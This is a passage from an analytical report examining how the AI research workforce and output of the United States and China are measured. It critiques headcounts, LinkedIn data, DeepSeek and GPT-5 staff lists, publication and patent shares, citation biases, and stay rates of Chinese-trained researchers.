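Stanford HAI gives a much larger American total of 220,520 "authors and inventors" in 2025. India is second with 50,460 and Germany third with 48,520. The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies people from research papers, datasets and new AI models. Stanford HAI's charts label them "top" authors and inventors, but the group is broad. 42% of those in the United States and only 19% of those in India have a doctorate.

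Zeki's data do not cover China, yet Stanford HAI (2026) claims in its list of main findings, published alongside the report, that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "of any country by far". Fortune (2026) quoted this claim and also mentioned "the edge the U.S. has over China in its talent pool", but data without China cannot establish such an edge. ThePrint (2026), an Indian news site, did tell its readers that Zeki tracks people outside China.

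Zeki's count of 220,520 Americans is not comparable with the 51,000 or 52,000 Chinese researchers counted by other sources, because it is between three and a half and sixteen times as large as those sources' totals for the United States. A count of China with Zeki's methods might put it ahead of the United States or behind.

### LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements

Many people work on AI without publishing anything. Analysts can find some of them through professional networks and job advertisements, but these sources cover the United States far better than China.

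*LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI website, sets two conditions for including a country. LinkedIn must cover at least 40% of the country's labor force, and the country must have at least 10 AI hires in any given month. The OECD makes an exception for India because of its growing importance in the world economy, but warns that the picture there may be less complete.

China has a labor force of more than 700 million, so it would need close to 300 million LinkedIn profiles to meet the first condition. It surely has far fewer, since LinkedIn closed its Chinese social network in 2021 and shut down the job-search app that replaced it in 2023. People in China who still keep a profile are probably more likely than their colleagues to have studied abroad or to work for a foreign company. A count of these profiles would make China's AI workforce look smaller and more international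 than it is. It could also miss people who return, because an engineer who moves from Seattle to Hangzhou and stops updating their profile will still appear in the American workforce.

LinkedIn members also describe their own skills, which can produce very large numbers. The property company CBRE put the "AI-skilled" workforce of the United States and Canada at 751,000 in June 2026, up 45% in a year and about three times Zeki's total for the same two countries. The State of AI (2026) pointed out that CBRE took this figure from LinkedIn, not from payrolls. Some of the growth must come from hiring, but an accountant who takes a short course and adds a skill to their profile could raise the total without changing jobs.

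Job advertisements measure what employers want. The White House report of January 2025 counted American advertisements that listed skills such as natural language processing or neural networks. These advertisements increased by 257% between 2015 and 2023, while job advertisements as a whole increased by 52%, so the share listing AI skills a little more than doubled. The report also found that, between 2015 and 2022, advertisements for AI software jobs grew by 31.7% a year, while doctorates in relevant subjects grew by 2.9% a year.

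The economists warned that the numbers of advertisements and degrees were too different in kind to compare directly, and that they could not separate the advertisements by the level of degree required. The number of advertisements may also differ from the number of people hired, because a company may post one advertisement for ten openings or fill a job without advertising it.

Degree statistics are no easier to compare between countries. American universities awarded 205 doctorates labelled "artificial intelligence" in 2022 and another 1,484 in computer science, but many of the computer science graduates could do the same work. The White House team judged 154 of 2,320 detailed fields of study relevant to AI. It could not do the same for China, which publishes figures only for broad fields such as "science".

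### Closed laboratories and people who write no papers

The companies that build the most capable models have become less visible in the research literature. In Stanford HAI's yearly lists of the 100 most cited AI publications, industry's count fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, even as companies released a growing share of notable models. The fall somewhat overstates their withdrawal, because Stanford HAI puts papers written jointly with universities in a separate category. Google had authors on seven of the top 100 in 2024, so at least one of those must have been a joint paper.

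Headcounts based on published papers probably miss more people in the United States than in China, since the most secretive laboratories are mainly American. Suppose five American laboratories each employ 1,000 researchers who publish nothing, and China has no such researchers. Adding these 5,000 people to Digital Science's count would raise the American total from 14,000 to 19,000, still far below China's 51,000.

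The same 5,000 people would make a much bigger difference to the NeurIPS figures. China's 2025 lead by workplace was 6.4 percentage points, or about 1,600 of the conference's 25,677 authors. It seems quite possible that American laboratories employ 1,600 more researchers of that standard who don't publish than Chinese laboratories do, which would put the two countries level.

Other people do work that rarely leads to authorship anywhere. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, credits an unusually wide range of staff on its papers. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, counted them by role:

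| Role | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering | 105 | 148 |
| Data annotation | 31 | 30 |
| Business and compliance | 18 | 17 |
| More than one role | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 156 | 197 |

Almost a third of the people credited on the V2 paper worked only in data annotation, business or compliance. DeepSeek's first paper, a few months earlier, had named 53 people from the business, compliance, annotation and design teams as contributors but not as authors. Forty of them became authors of later papers. Counting authors would therefore have added 40 AI researchers, although they could have been doing the same jobs as before.

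### What the American staff lists show

Lists of a model's contributors or a laboratory's staff include some of the people whom conference samples miss. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% (about 72) had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

This share is surprisingly low, given that about 35% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree and that the GPT-5 analysis also counted people whose only Chinese degree was a master's. One explanation is that the 483 include marketing, design and leadership staff as well as researchers. If all 72 Chinese-educated contributors were researchers, and researchers made up only 207 of the 483, the share among researchers would also be 35%. Another is that the NeurIPS sample includes doctoral students at American universities, many of whom come from China. The published percentage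 can't show how much each difference matters.

A staff list may also include people whom the NeurIPS method could not classify. The White House report mentions that OpenAI has hired researchers just out of high school. They have no undergraduate degree, so they would have no country of origin under that method.

The evidence about Meta is thinner. The Economist cited a leaked list of the first researchers at the company's superintelligence laboratory, on which half were described as being from China. The magazine did not say how many names were on the list or whether "from" referred to birthplace, citizenship or education. The number matters because a few departures can noticeably change the share on a short list. If the list had 40 names, the departure of four researchers from China would lower their share from 50% to 44%. Meta also chose these people for a new laboratory that it was staffing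 quickly, so they may not resemble its other AI researchers.

### Where did DeepSeek's researchers come from?

To find out how much DeepSeek had relied on people with experience abroad, Zegart and Johnston collected the 223 names on the company's first five papers. They found 211 of these people in OpenAlex and obtained institutional histories for 201.

| Institutions in the person's record | People | Share of 201 |
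|---|---|---|
| Only Chinese institutions | 111 | 55% |
| At least one Chinese institution | 197 | 98% |
| At least one American institution | 49 | 24% |
| Most recently a Chinese institution | 171 | 85% |
| Most recently an American institution | 15 | 7% |

(The rows overlap, so they do not add up to 100%.)

Of the 49 people with an American connection, 31 had it for one year, nine for two to four years and nine for five years or longer. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train leading AI researchers at home, and that American universities often train people who later leave.

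The first conclusion is probably right, but the detailed figures are doubtful. Everyone on the list had recently contributed to a Chinese company's papers, so it is odd that 30 of the 201 had their latest affiliation outside China. A few could have been interns or have changed jobs, but the American institutions in the data include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer center in Houston, and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen. The records place Dejian Yang, one of R1's core contributors, at a British branch of the drug research company Pharmaron. They also show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although published accounts of Liang's life describe an education and career in China.

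OpenAlex has probably merged the records of some DeepSeek staff with those of other scientists who have the same name. Such mistakes add foreign institutions to the records of people who never left China, so the true share of staff with purely Chinese careers may be well above 55%, and the share with American experience may be well below 24%.

Mistaken identities would also affect the finding that staff with American connections were the most accomplished, averaging more than 2,000 citations each. A profile that combines two people tends to have more citations and more institutions, so American connections and high citation counts would be correlated even if time in the United States made no difference. The same problem weakens Zegart and Johnston's argument that the team was more experienced than news reports had suggested.

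One error runs in the opposite direction because OpenAlex takes institutions from publications, not diplomas. Someone who earned a master's degree in London but published nothing there would appear never to have left China.

The Economist looked at degrees instead and found that none of the 18 people DeepSeek named as R1's core contributors had one from outside China. Zegart and Johnston list foreign affiliations for at least four of them, though these could reflect research visits, short jobs or mistaken identities. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's model as the work of "a team entirely educated in China". That matches The Economist's finding for the core contributors, but the Hoover data do not support it for the whole team.

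Johnston and Zegart extended their study to seven papers in an update from the Hoover Institution (2026). The list grew to 356 people, 271 of them with known affiliations. Of those 271, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, nearly the same share as before, and 80 (30%) had some American affiliation.

Missing records are a bigger problem in the update. Affiliations were unknown for 24% of the authors, compared with 10% in the first study. If all 85 of these people had spent their careers in China, the purely Chinese share would be 65%, and if none had, it would be 41%. The higher end is more likely. In the first study, ten people had OpenAlex profiles but no affiliations, and their short publication records suggested that they were early in their careers and so had had less time to work abroad.

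### Why the lists cannot be pooled

It is tempting to combine these lists into one estimate of the Chinese share of frontier AI staff, but they measure different things:

| List | People | Who is on it | Measure of a link to China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 483 | Researchers, marketing, design and leadership staff | At least one Chinese degree | 15% |
| Meta's superintelligence laboratory | Not given | First researchers, from a leaked list | Described as from China | 50% |
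| DeepSeek, first five papers | 201 of 223 | Paper authors, including annotation and business staff | At least one affiliation with a Chinese institution | 98% |

Even the two American lists don't produce a meaningful average. The Chinese share would be about 33% if each company had equal weight, but about 18% if each person had equal weight and Meta's list had 40 names. Neither figure would be much evidence about Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which are not included.

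Laboratory staff lists connect people to particular models, which conference samples cannot do. NeurIPS data show that more Chinese graduates now work in China, but not whether they can build a leading model there. DeepSeek's author lists show that a Chinese company built one with a team that had mostly, and perhaps almost entirely, trained in China. The GPT-5 list shows that dozens of people with Chinese degrees worked on one of America's most important models, whatever their exact share of its research staff.

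The lists also show how small such teams can be. DeepSeek credited about 200 people on the R1 paper, not all of them researchers. That number is equal to about 0.4% of the 51,000 active AI researchers Digital Science counts in China. A country with far fewer researchers could assemble a team of that size, so a lead of tens of thousands in a national headcount is weak evidence about who will build the best models.

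## What do papers, citations and patents measure?

Output statistics usually assign papers and their citations to the country of the author's institution. If a Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua publishes ten papers as a doctoral student at Stanford, all ten count as American output. In the Carnegie Endowment study, which classifies researchers by first degree, the same person adds one to China's total. About one in eight authors at NeurIPS 2025 had a first degree from China and worked in the United States, so people whom the talent studies class as Chinese produce a good part of American output.

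If the student later takes a job in Hangzhou, the new papers count as Chinese, while the ten old ones still count as American. A paper with a single author can count for both countries if that author holds posts in both.

### 18% or 36% of AI papers?

In the newest AI Index figures, from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), China had 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) gives China 35.9% and the United States 12.0% for 2025. Both studies use the same database, OpenAlex, and list Hong Kong separately from mainland China.

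Most of the difference comes from papers without a known country. They make up 39.3% of Stanford HAI's total, while Hung's shares cover only papers with a known affiliation, about half of those in the database. Removing the unknowns from Stanford HAI's figures and comparing the same year brings the two studies much closer:

| AI publications | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2024, all | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 to 1 |
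| Stanford HAI, 2024, known country only | 29.2% | 12.0% | 2.4 to 1 |
| Hung, 2024 | 33.1% | 11.2%* | 3.0 to 1 |
| Hung, 2025 (provisional) | 35.9% | 12.0% | 3.0 to 1 |

*Calculated from the 2025 share and its growth rate.

The remaining four-point gap for China probably arises because the studies define AI papers and divide credit differently. Stanford HAI covers English-language computer science publications and uses a program to identify those on AI, including computer vision and robotics, from their titles and abstracts. Hung follows the OECD in counting only papers that the database has tagged as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", which excludes papers on computer vision or language processing that have neither tag.

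A broader definition can raise or lower China's share of papers, depending on who wrote the papers it adds. Suppose 100 papers meet a narrow definition, 33 of them Chinese, and a broad one adds 50 more. If 20 of the added papers are Chinese, China's share rises to 35%, and if 10 are, it falls to 29%. A very selective definition can even change which country leads. In Dongbi Data's count of high-quality papers, the United States was slightly ahead over the decade to 2024.

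The studies also count papers differently. Hung divides the credit for each paper among its authors, while Stanford HAI gives full credit to every country involved. Stanford HAI's shares still add up to exactly 100%, so they are presumably shares of all credits rather than of all papers. If so, somewhat more than 17.8% of papers have at least one author in China.

Missing addresses can also create false trends. Stanford HAI reports that the American share of publications fell by three percentage points in 2024, but the share of papers with no known country jumped in the same year. The American share of citations fell only from 13.0% to 12.6%, so much of the apparent drop in publications probably comes from a change in the database. China's share in Hung's series also dips oddly, from 29% in 2010 to 17% in 2015, and then doubles. Chinese research was growing quickly in those years, so changes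 in the database's coverage may explain part of the dip.

### From all papers to notable models

China's lead is largest when every paper counts, and the United States leads among the most cited papers and the most important models. Stanford HAI sums this up as "China leads in research, while the U.S. leads in notable model development". Its figures are:

| Measure | Year | Out of | China | United States |
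|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 2024 | All credits with a known country | 29.2% | 12.0% |
| Citations | 2024 | All AI citations | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Most cited papers | 2024 | 100 papers | 41 | 46 |
| Notable models | 2025 | 102 models | 35 | 59 |

The American lead in the top 100 fell from 31 papers in 2021 to five in 2024. In 2021, 64 of the papers had an author in the United States and 33 had one in China. The 2024 lead depends on whether Hong Kong, which had authors on 15 of that year's papers, is counted as part of China. If it is, China would lead if at least six of those 15 had no author on the mainland. The 2024 list may still change, because that year's papers are still gathering citations.

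China's lead may not shrink steadily as the bar rises, since Hung's figures show a larger lead among "high-impact" papers than among all papers. Hung calls a paper "high-impact" if its citations per year put it in the top quarter of AI papers. Among the 12 countries and blocs compared, China had about 38% of all papers in 2025 and 48% of the high-impact ones, while the United States had 15–16% of all papers and 13–14% of the high-impact ones. These are not shares of the world total, and France, Germany and Spain count twice, once alone and once within the European Union. The top quarter is also a fairly low bar compared with Stanford HAI's top 100, which are about one paper in 2,600.

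The two studies also give conflicting figures for citations per paper. Dividing Stanford HAI's citation shares by its publication shares suggests that the average American paper attracts about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. Hung reports that Chinese papers have averaged more citations than American ones since around 2019, with about 38 against 15 in 2025. If the 2025 figures cover papers published that year, an average of 38 is hard to believe, because those papers had been out for little more than a year at most. This part of Hung's data deserves little weight until someone can explain it.

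The list of notable models is more selective than a count of publications, and it also covers the work of different institutions. Universities and other academic institutions produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, whereas companies alone produced 93 of the 102 notable models in 2025. The American lead in models is therefore better evidence about American companies than about American researchers in general.

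The research group Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand, using criteria such as record performance, historical significance and frequent citation. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. The number also depends on how often companies release new models. OpenAI had 20 models on the list and Google had 14, together almost as many as China.

The figures can also change after publication. An earlier version of the same chapter, using Epoch AI's data from February 2026, credited the United States with 50 models and China with 30. The updated version, using data from April, has 59 and 35. The total number of models rose by only seven, from 95 to 102, while the credits for the countries in the chart rose by 18, so most of the change must come from assigning countries to models already on the list. The American lead is about the same in both versions, at 1.7 to 1.

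### Whom do researchers cite?

Citations measure how much attention a paper receives, which depends only partly on its quality. Survey papers and papers in large fields have an advantage. Stanford HAI counted about 118,000 papers on computer vision in 2024 and 11,500 on logic and reasoning, so an excellent paper on logic has far fewer potential readers to cite it. A country that specializes in vision will tend to have more papers near the top of a citation ranking than a country that specializes in logic and does equally good work.

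Researchers also tend to cite work from their own country. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, tried to separate this habit from differences in the quality and quantity of research. They used 39.35 million publications from 2000 to 2022, with authors in 3,794 cities and 95 countries, and removed citations by researchers to their own work. Their model predicts how often papers from city *i* will cite papers from city *j*:

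λ = α · f(t) · nᵢ · nⱼ · θⱼ · C ÷ dᵝ

Here nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of papers from the two cities, d is the distance between them, and f(t) allows for the years between the two publications. θⱼ is how readily researchers cite the second city's work in general, whether because it is good or because its universities are famous. C is the preference of the first city's country for the second city's country. It is above 1 if there are more citations than the other terms predict and below 1 if there are fewer. (α sets the overall level of citations, and β sets how much distance matters.)

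The results for C were:

- Both American and Chinese researchers strongly favored work from their own country.
- Other countries cited American work more than the model predicted and Chinese work less, although their reluctance to cite Chinese work had declined.
- Chinese researchers favored American work far more than American researchers favored Chinese work.

Researchers' preference for citing work from their own country raises both countries' citation shares, while the citing habits of researchers from other countries raise America's and lower China's. America's share is therefore too high, but China's could be too high or too low. As an invented example of how these effects might combine, suppose China writes 30% of all papers and the United States 12%, and the papers are equally good. Without any bias, each country's share of citations would then match its share of papers.

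| Citation habits | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 30% | 12% |
| Chinese and American authors are twice as likely to cite a paper from home | 34% | 12% |
| Also, foreigners are 25% more likely to cite American papers and 20% less likely to cite Chinese ones | 31% | 15% |

The same preference for citing work from home helps China much more than the United States, because China has more authors. Adding foreign authors' preference for American work brings China's share almost back to where it started and leaves the American share a quarter too high. The example assumes that every paper cites the same number of others and that authors elsewhere do not favor their own countries. If the preference for home were stronger, or the preference for American work weaker, China's share could be too high as well.

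These biases may help explain why different cut-offs give conflicting results. A Chinese paper may be able to reach the top quarter with citations from other Chinese researchers alone, because there are so many of them. A paper in the world's top 100 probably needs citations from around the world, so the general preference for American work matters more at that level.

Wu and colleagues studied science as a whole and counted only journal articles, while many important AI papers appear at conferences. What their model measures as national preference may also reflect other causes, such as language or differences in the topics that countries study. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) examined about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. They found that the United States and China cited each other less than their overall numbers of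 citations would predict, and that the gap had widened since 2000. This supports the view that the same habits exist in AI, but the study combined citations in both directions, so it cannot show which country neglects the other more.

### Does China hold 70% of AI patents?

The claim that China holds about 70% of the world's AI patents comes from the AI Index, which reports shares of the patents granted in a single year. In the 2026 edition, China had 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024, and the United States had 12.1%. The 70% figure is probably China's share for 2023, from the previous edition.

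CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* states that China "holds 97,990 AI patents", but that is only the number granted in 2024. Patents usually last up to 20 years if the owner keeps paying the fees, so China must hold many more. Its share of all AI patents still in force is presumably below its 74% share of 2024 grants, because its share of new grants was under 20% a decade ago. It may not be far below, since annual grants worldwide rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024 and recent grants make up most of the total.

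What one counts as a patent matters even more. An application is a request for protection, which a patent office may refuse. A granted patent applies only in the territory of the office that granted it, so a company that wants protection in several countries must apply in each or use a regional office. A patent family is the group of filings that cover the same invention. If a company in Shenzhen applies to patent one invention in China, the United States, South Korea and Japan, and only Japan refuses, it has four applications, three grants and one family. A company that applies for three small improvements in China alone, and succeeds each time, has three of each.

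| Count | One invention, four countries | Three inventions, China only |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4 | 3 |
| Grants | 3 | 3 |
| Families | 1 | 3 |
| Families protected in more than one country | 1 | 0 |

Applying for patents abroad is expensive, so companies tend to do it for inventions they consider valuable. Counting only patent families with protection in several countries therefore removes many minor patents. Stanford HAI's 74.2% isn't filtered this way, so an invention protected only in China counts as much as one protected around the world. China's share of internationally protected inventions could be much lower.

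The analysis may also assign patents to the office that handled them and not to the inventor's country. Another of Stanford HAI's patent charts suggests this, because it lists the European Patent Office and WIPO, the UN's patent agency, alongside the countries. If so, a patent that Samsung obtained in Beijing would be part of the 74.2%, and Huawei's American patents would be part of the 12.1%.

American AI patents receive more citations from other patents than Chinese ones do. Of the citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, 51.9% went to American patents and 29.8% to Chinese patents. Stanford HAI contrasts the 51.9% with the American share of only 12.1% of patents, but the two percentages cover different periods. The American share of patents was often much higher between 2010 and 2024, reaching 42.8% in 2015. Older patents have also had more time to attract citations.

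Age probably doesn't fully explain the American lead in citations, since Stanford HAI estimates that 19% of American AI patents remain uncited after ten years, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. But patents, like papers, tend to cite work from the same country, and citation rules differ between countries. American applicants must disclose the relevant earlier inventions they know of, which leads to long lists of citations. American patents often cite Chinese ones, but the reverse is much less common, unlike the pattern Wu and colleagues found for papers.

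### Papers that count for both countries

Anyone dividing research into American and Chinese output has to decide how to count papers from both countries. For WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, the journalist Will Knight used an AI coding tool to search the author lists of NeurIPS papers for American and Chinese institutions, and checked as many of the results as possible by hand. In 2024, 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0%) listed institutions from both countries. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 (2.7%) did. The rise in the number of joint papers and the fall in their share are both too small to mean much.

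Stanford HAI uses whole counting, which credits each of the 141 papers once to the United States and once to China. Suppose that another 2,000 papers had Chinese institutions but no American ones, and another 1,700 had American institutions but no Chinese ones. Whole counting would give China 2,141 papers and the United States 1,841. Splitting the joint papers equally would give them about 2,070 and 1,770. China leads by 300 papers in both cases, so the choice of rule makes little difference to this comparison.

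Double counting may matter more among highly cited papers. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, a study of five million AI papers, found that joint papers have more impact, so they are probably more common at the top. In Stanford HAI's chart of the top 100 papers for 2024, ten countries have 155 credits, which means some papers are credited to more than one country. Adding America's 46 to China's 41 would therefore count any papers they wrote together twice. If there were 15 such papers, for example, the two countries would have taken part in 72 of the 100, not 87.

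WIRED counts institutions, so its figure is also a poor measure of the links between people. A paper that a Tsinghua graduate and an Ohio State graduate write together at Stanford does not count as a US-Chinese collaboration, but a paper by a single author with jobs at Stanford and Tsinghua would.

The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) reported, from Georgetown University data, that researchers in the United States and China had written more than 46,000 AI papers together over a decade, more than any other pair of countries, and described them as "closely linked". But the two largest producers of research would have many joint papers even if everyone chose foreign partners at random. Gallo and colleagues tested for this by generating random networks in which each country kept, on average, its real number of international collaborations and partner countries. The United States and China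 wrote fewer papers together than in the random networks, and the shortfall grew between 2000 and 2021, even as the number of joint papers increased.

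## Are Chinese researchers leaving the United States?

About one in eight authors at NeurIPS 2025 took a first degree in China and worked in the United States, so American research would suffer if such people left. News reports disagree about whether they are leaving. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported that the vast majority had stayed, while Liu (2026), in *The returnees*, described a "talent reversal" in which a growing number are going back to China. Both could be right, because people use the word "leaving" for three different events:

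- A researcher already established in the United States moves away.
- A new graduate of an American university takes a job in another country.
- A student who might once have gone to the United States for a doctorate stays in China.

The evidence is strongest for students staying in China, although that involves nobody leaving the United States at all.

### One hundred researchers, six years later

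Sheehan and Zhuang went back to MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Exactly 100 of them had a first degree from China and were doing research at American institutions that year. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each of the 100 worked:

| Position in 2025 | People |
|---|---|
| At American companies | 41 |
| Professors at American universities | 40 |
| Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the US | 6 |
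| At Chinese companies and universities | 10 |
| At institutions in other countries | 3 |

After six years, 87 of the 100 researchers were still at American institutions, so a little over 2% left each year on average. If the 100 are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is 79% to 92% for the share who stayed and about 6% to 17% for the share who moved to China.

The percentages published for the whole sample imply about 108 such people rather than 100, perhaps because some records were incomplete. Even if the other eight had all left, 81% would have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified researchers by institution, so someone who moved to an American company's office in Beijing might still be counted among the 87 who stayed.

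Many of the 100 were probably students in 2019, since more than half of the Chinese authors at American institutions seem to have been students the year before. The follow-up therefore includes people who finished a doctorate in the early 2020s and had to choose where to work during pandemic travel bans, long visa delays and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Sheehan told KrASIA that it was "honestly quite surprising" how well the United States had kept these people.

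However, everyone in the group had arrived in the United States by 2019, so their careers can't show whether a student who arrived in 2022 will stay, or how many students no longer apply.

### Why China's retention rate rose

Depending on the source, China's retention rate was between 34% and 37% in 2019, 57% or 58% in 2022, and 68% or 69% in 2025. The rate can rise even if no researchers return to China, because it also rises when more researchers who never left begin to publish. Suppose 100 Chinese graduates publish at a conference, 40 of them working in China and 60 abroad. A few years later, another 100 who have never left China join them at the conference. Now 140 of the 200 work in China, so the retention rate has risen from 40% to 70%, although the same 60 people are still abroad.

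If the studies' shares hold for all NeurIPS authors, the number of Chinese graduates at American institutions rose from at most 900 in 2019 to between 3,100 and 3,600 in 2025, while the number in China rose from about 600 to about 10,100. The group in the United States therefore more than tripled while China's retention rate roughly doubled.

Two more figures from The Economist allow an estimate of how much of the rise came from researchers returning to China. By 2025, three-fifths of researchers, presumably those with Chinese first degrees, had continued their studies in China. Among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12% had returned by 2019 and 28% by 2025. For the overall retention rate to be 68%, about 95% of those who went to graduate school in China must also work there. The table is based on the assumption that this share was the same in 2019.

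| | 2019 | 2025 | 2025, with returns still at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to graduate school in China | 27%* | 60% | 60% |
| Of these, work in China | 95%* | 95%* | 95%* |
| Of those with foreign graduate degrees, work in China | 12% | 28% | 12% |
| Retention rate | 34% | 68% | 62% |

*Inferred from the other figures.

By this estimate, only about six of the 34 points came from a higher rate of return. The rest came from people who went to graduate school in China and stayed. The estimate is rough because it assumes every author went to graduate school, but the error would have to be very large for returns to be the main cause.

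### How 28% can have returned when 87% stayed

The rise from 12% to 28% still looks hard to reconcile with Sheehan and Zhuang's result. The difference is partly because the two figures cover different people. The Economist's figure includes people with graduate degrees from any foreign country, including Britain and Singapore, even if they went home long ago. Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers include no one who had returned before 2019.

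The rest is arithmetic. Take 100 people with foreign graduate degrees in 2019, 12 of them in China and 88 abroad. If 10% of those abroad move to China over six years, as in the follow-up, about 21 of the 100 will be there in 2025. The share could then reach 28% in either of these ways:

- **Younger graduates return more often.** Another 100 people finish graduate school abroad, and 35 of them go to China. That makes 56 out of 200, or 28%.
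- **People abroad stop publishing.** A third of those still abroad join companies that keep their research secret, so they no longer appear at NeurIPS. The 21 in China are then 28% of the 74 who remain in the data, although nobody else has moved.

Only the first explanation would mean that new graduates behave differently. The second is also plausible, since 41 of the 87 who stayed now work for companies.

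The share of returnees could also rise if fewer students went abroad. MacroPolo recorded a graduate degree even if the author had not finished it. If The Economist did the same, it counted a doctoral student at Stanford as someone with a foreign graduate degree who had not returned. Having fewer such students would raise the share even if no more researchers returned.

### Doctoral stay rates

Stay rates are a more direct test of whether new graduates leave. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) traced the careers of 2,000 people who had recently earned AI doctorates in the United States. Remco Zwetsloot, one of the researchers, wrote in Good Authority, a political science site, that around 90% of the international graduates of 2018 initially stayed to work, about the same share as in 2014. More than 80% were still in the country after five years, as were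 more than 90% of the Chinese graduates.

Official figures cover all of science and engineering. NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for the subject, publishes stay rates for people who held temporary visas when they received their doctorates:

| | After 5 years (graduates of 2015–17) | After 10 years (graduates of 2010–12) |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 71% | 65% |
| China, including Hong Kong | 88% | 81% |
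| India | 79% | 77% |
| South Korea | 57% | 43% |
| Europe | 55% | 67% |
| Computer and mathematical sciences, all countries | 79% | 63% |

The columns describe different people, so they do not show that 7% of Chinese graduates leave between their fifth and tenth years. The European row makes this obvious, because its figure rises by 12 points, and the share of a group that has stayed since graduation does not normally grow.

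NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) covers the graduates of 2017–19. In 2023, 32,650 of them lived in the United States and 11,800 lived abroad, a stay rate of about 73%. The rate for the graduates of 2015–17 was slightly lower, at 71%, so there was no general exodus of recent doctoral graduates up to early 2023. These figures combine all countries and all science and engineering fields, however, so the stay rate of Chinese graduates in AI could still have fallen.

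These rates come from a survey of about a tenth of past graduates, roughly 65% of whom reply. People who have moved abroad are harder to reach, which may make the stay rates too high. The National Science Foundation warned in the 2019 edition that this problem could be serious in the figures for individual countries, according to a CSET passage quoted by OODA Loop.

Another survey asks graduates about their plans as they finish. Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham found little evidence in it that the United States was becoming less attractive to Chinese students, and noted that graduates' plans correlate strongly with what they later do. In each year from 2005 to 2018, only about 10% of Chinese computer science PhD graduates said they planned to leave. However, NCSES keeps graduates who don't answer the question in the total, so a rise in missing answers would look like a fall in the share planning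 to stay.

Hardly any comparable data exist for master's students, who made up 79% of international AI graduates according to Zwetsloot. People worried about a brain drain often cite China's Ministry of Education instead, which reported that eight students returned in 2018 for every ten who left to study abroad. That ratio covers every country, subject and degree. It also compares the students who returned that year with a different group who had just left. If departures halved and returns stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 16 for every ten, even though nobody had become more likely to return.

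### Finding a move in a list of papers

Publications offer a way around the surveys, because most papers give the author's institution. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, used them to follow people with American doctorates in science and engineering:

1. They collected about 800,000 dissertations from 1980 to 2019.
2. A program matched the dissertations to later papers by the same person, using names, subject matter, citations and co-authors. Names alone were a poor guide. Among possible matches for East Asian names, only about 6% were correct.
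3. They worked out the country of each address themselves, because the labels in the OpenAlex database missed many foreign institutions and leaned toward Western ones.
4. They recorded a departure when a graduate's papers from foreign addresses outnumbered those from American addresses for two years in a row. They applied this rule only to graduates with at least five matched papers.

Suppose someone with a Stanford doctorate publishes only from Seattle through 2018. In 2019 they publish one paper from Seattle and two from Hangzhou, and in 2020 three from Hangzhou. Under the rule, their move to China dates to 2019. If they had gone back to Seattle in 2020 and published only from there, their time in Hangzhou would have counted as a visit.

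The researchers then checked the rule against ORCID, a public registry where scientists list their own jobs. About 85% of the people the rule identified as having moved had done so, and it found about 80% of those who moved. These errors nearly cancel out in a total, so if 25% of graduates had left, the rule would give about 24%. A stricter version, which required four years abroad and more certain matches, would give 18%, and a looser one 29%. The choice of rule can therefore change a published departure rate by 11 points, even with the same data.

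By the main rule, 10% to 12% of graduates left within five years and 25% within 15 years. Among those who wrote dissertations on AI, 20% to 30% left within 15 years. Departure rates have been broadly stable for decades.

The 25% in the title is a share of all graduates, Americans included, while NCSES counts only those on temporary visas. Shvadron and colleagues found that the five-year departure rate was about a quarter of the foreign share of graduates. If everyone who left was a foreigner, then about three-quarters of the foreigners stayed. That is close to the official 71% to 73%, which is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses.

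For AI, the main weakness of publication data is that they do not track people who stop publishing. Someone who joins a secretive laboratory in San Francisco or a start-up in Hangzhou may never publish again, and the rule would not detect any later move. The study also includes no one who graduated after 2019.

Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) cites a Stanford center's finding that the number of ethnically Chinese scientists whose affiliation changed from overseas to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. These figures are counts, not rates, and they cover all of science and every foreign country.

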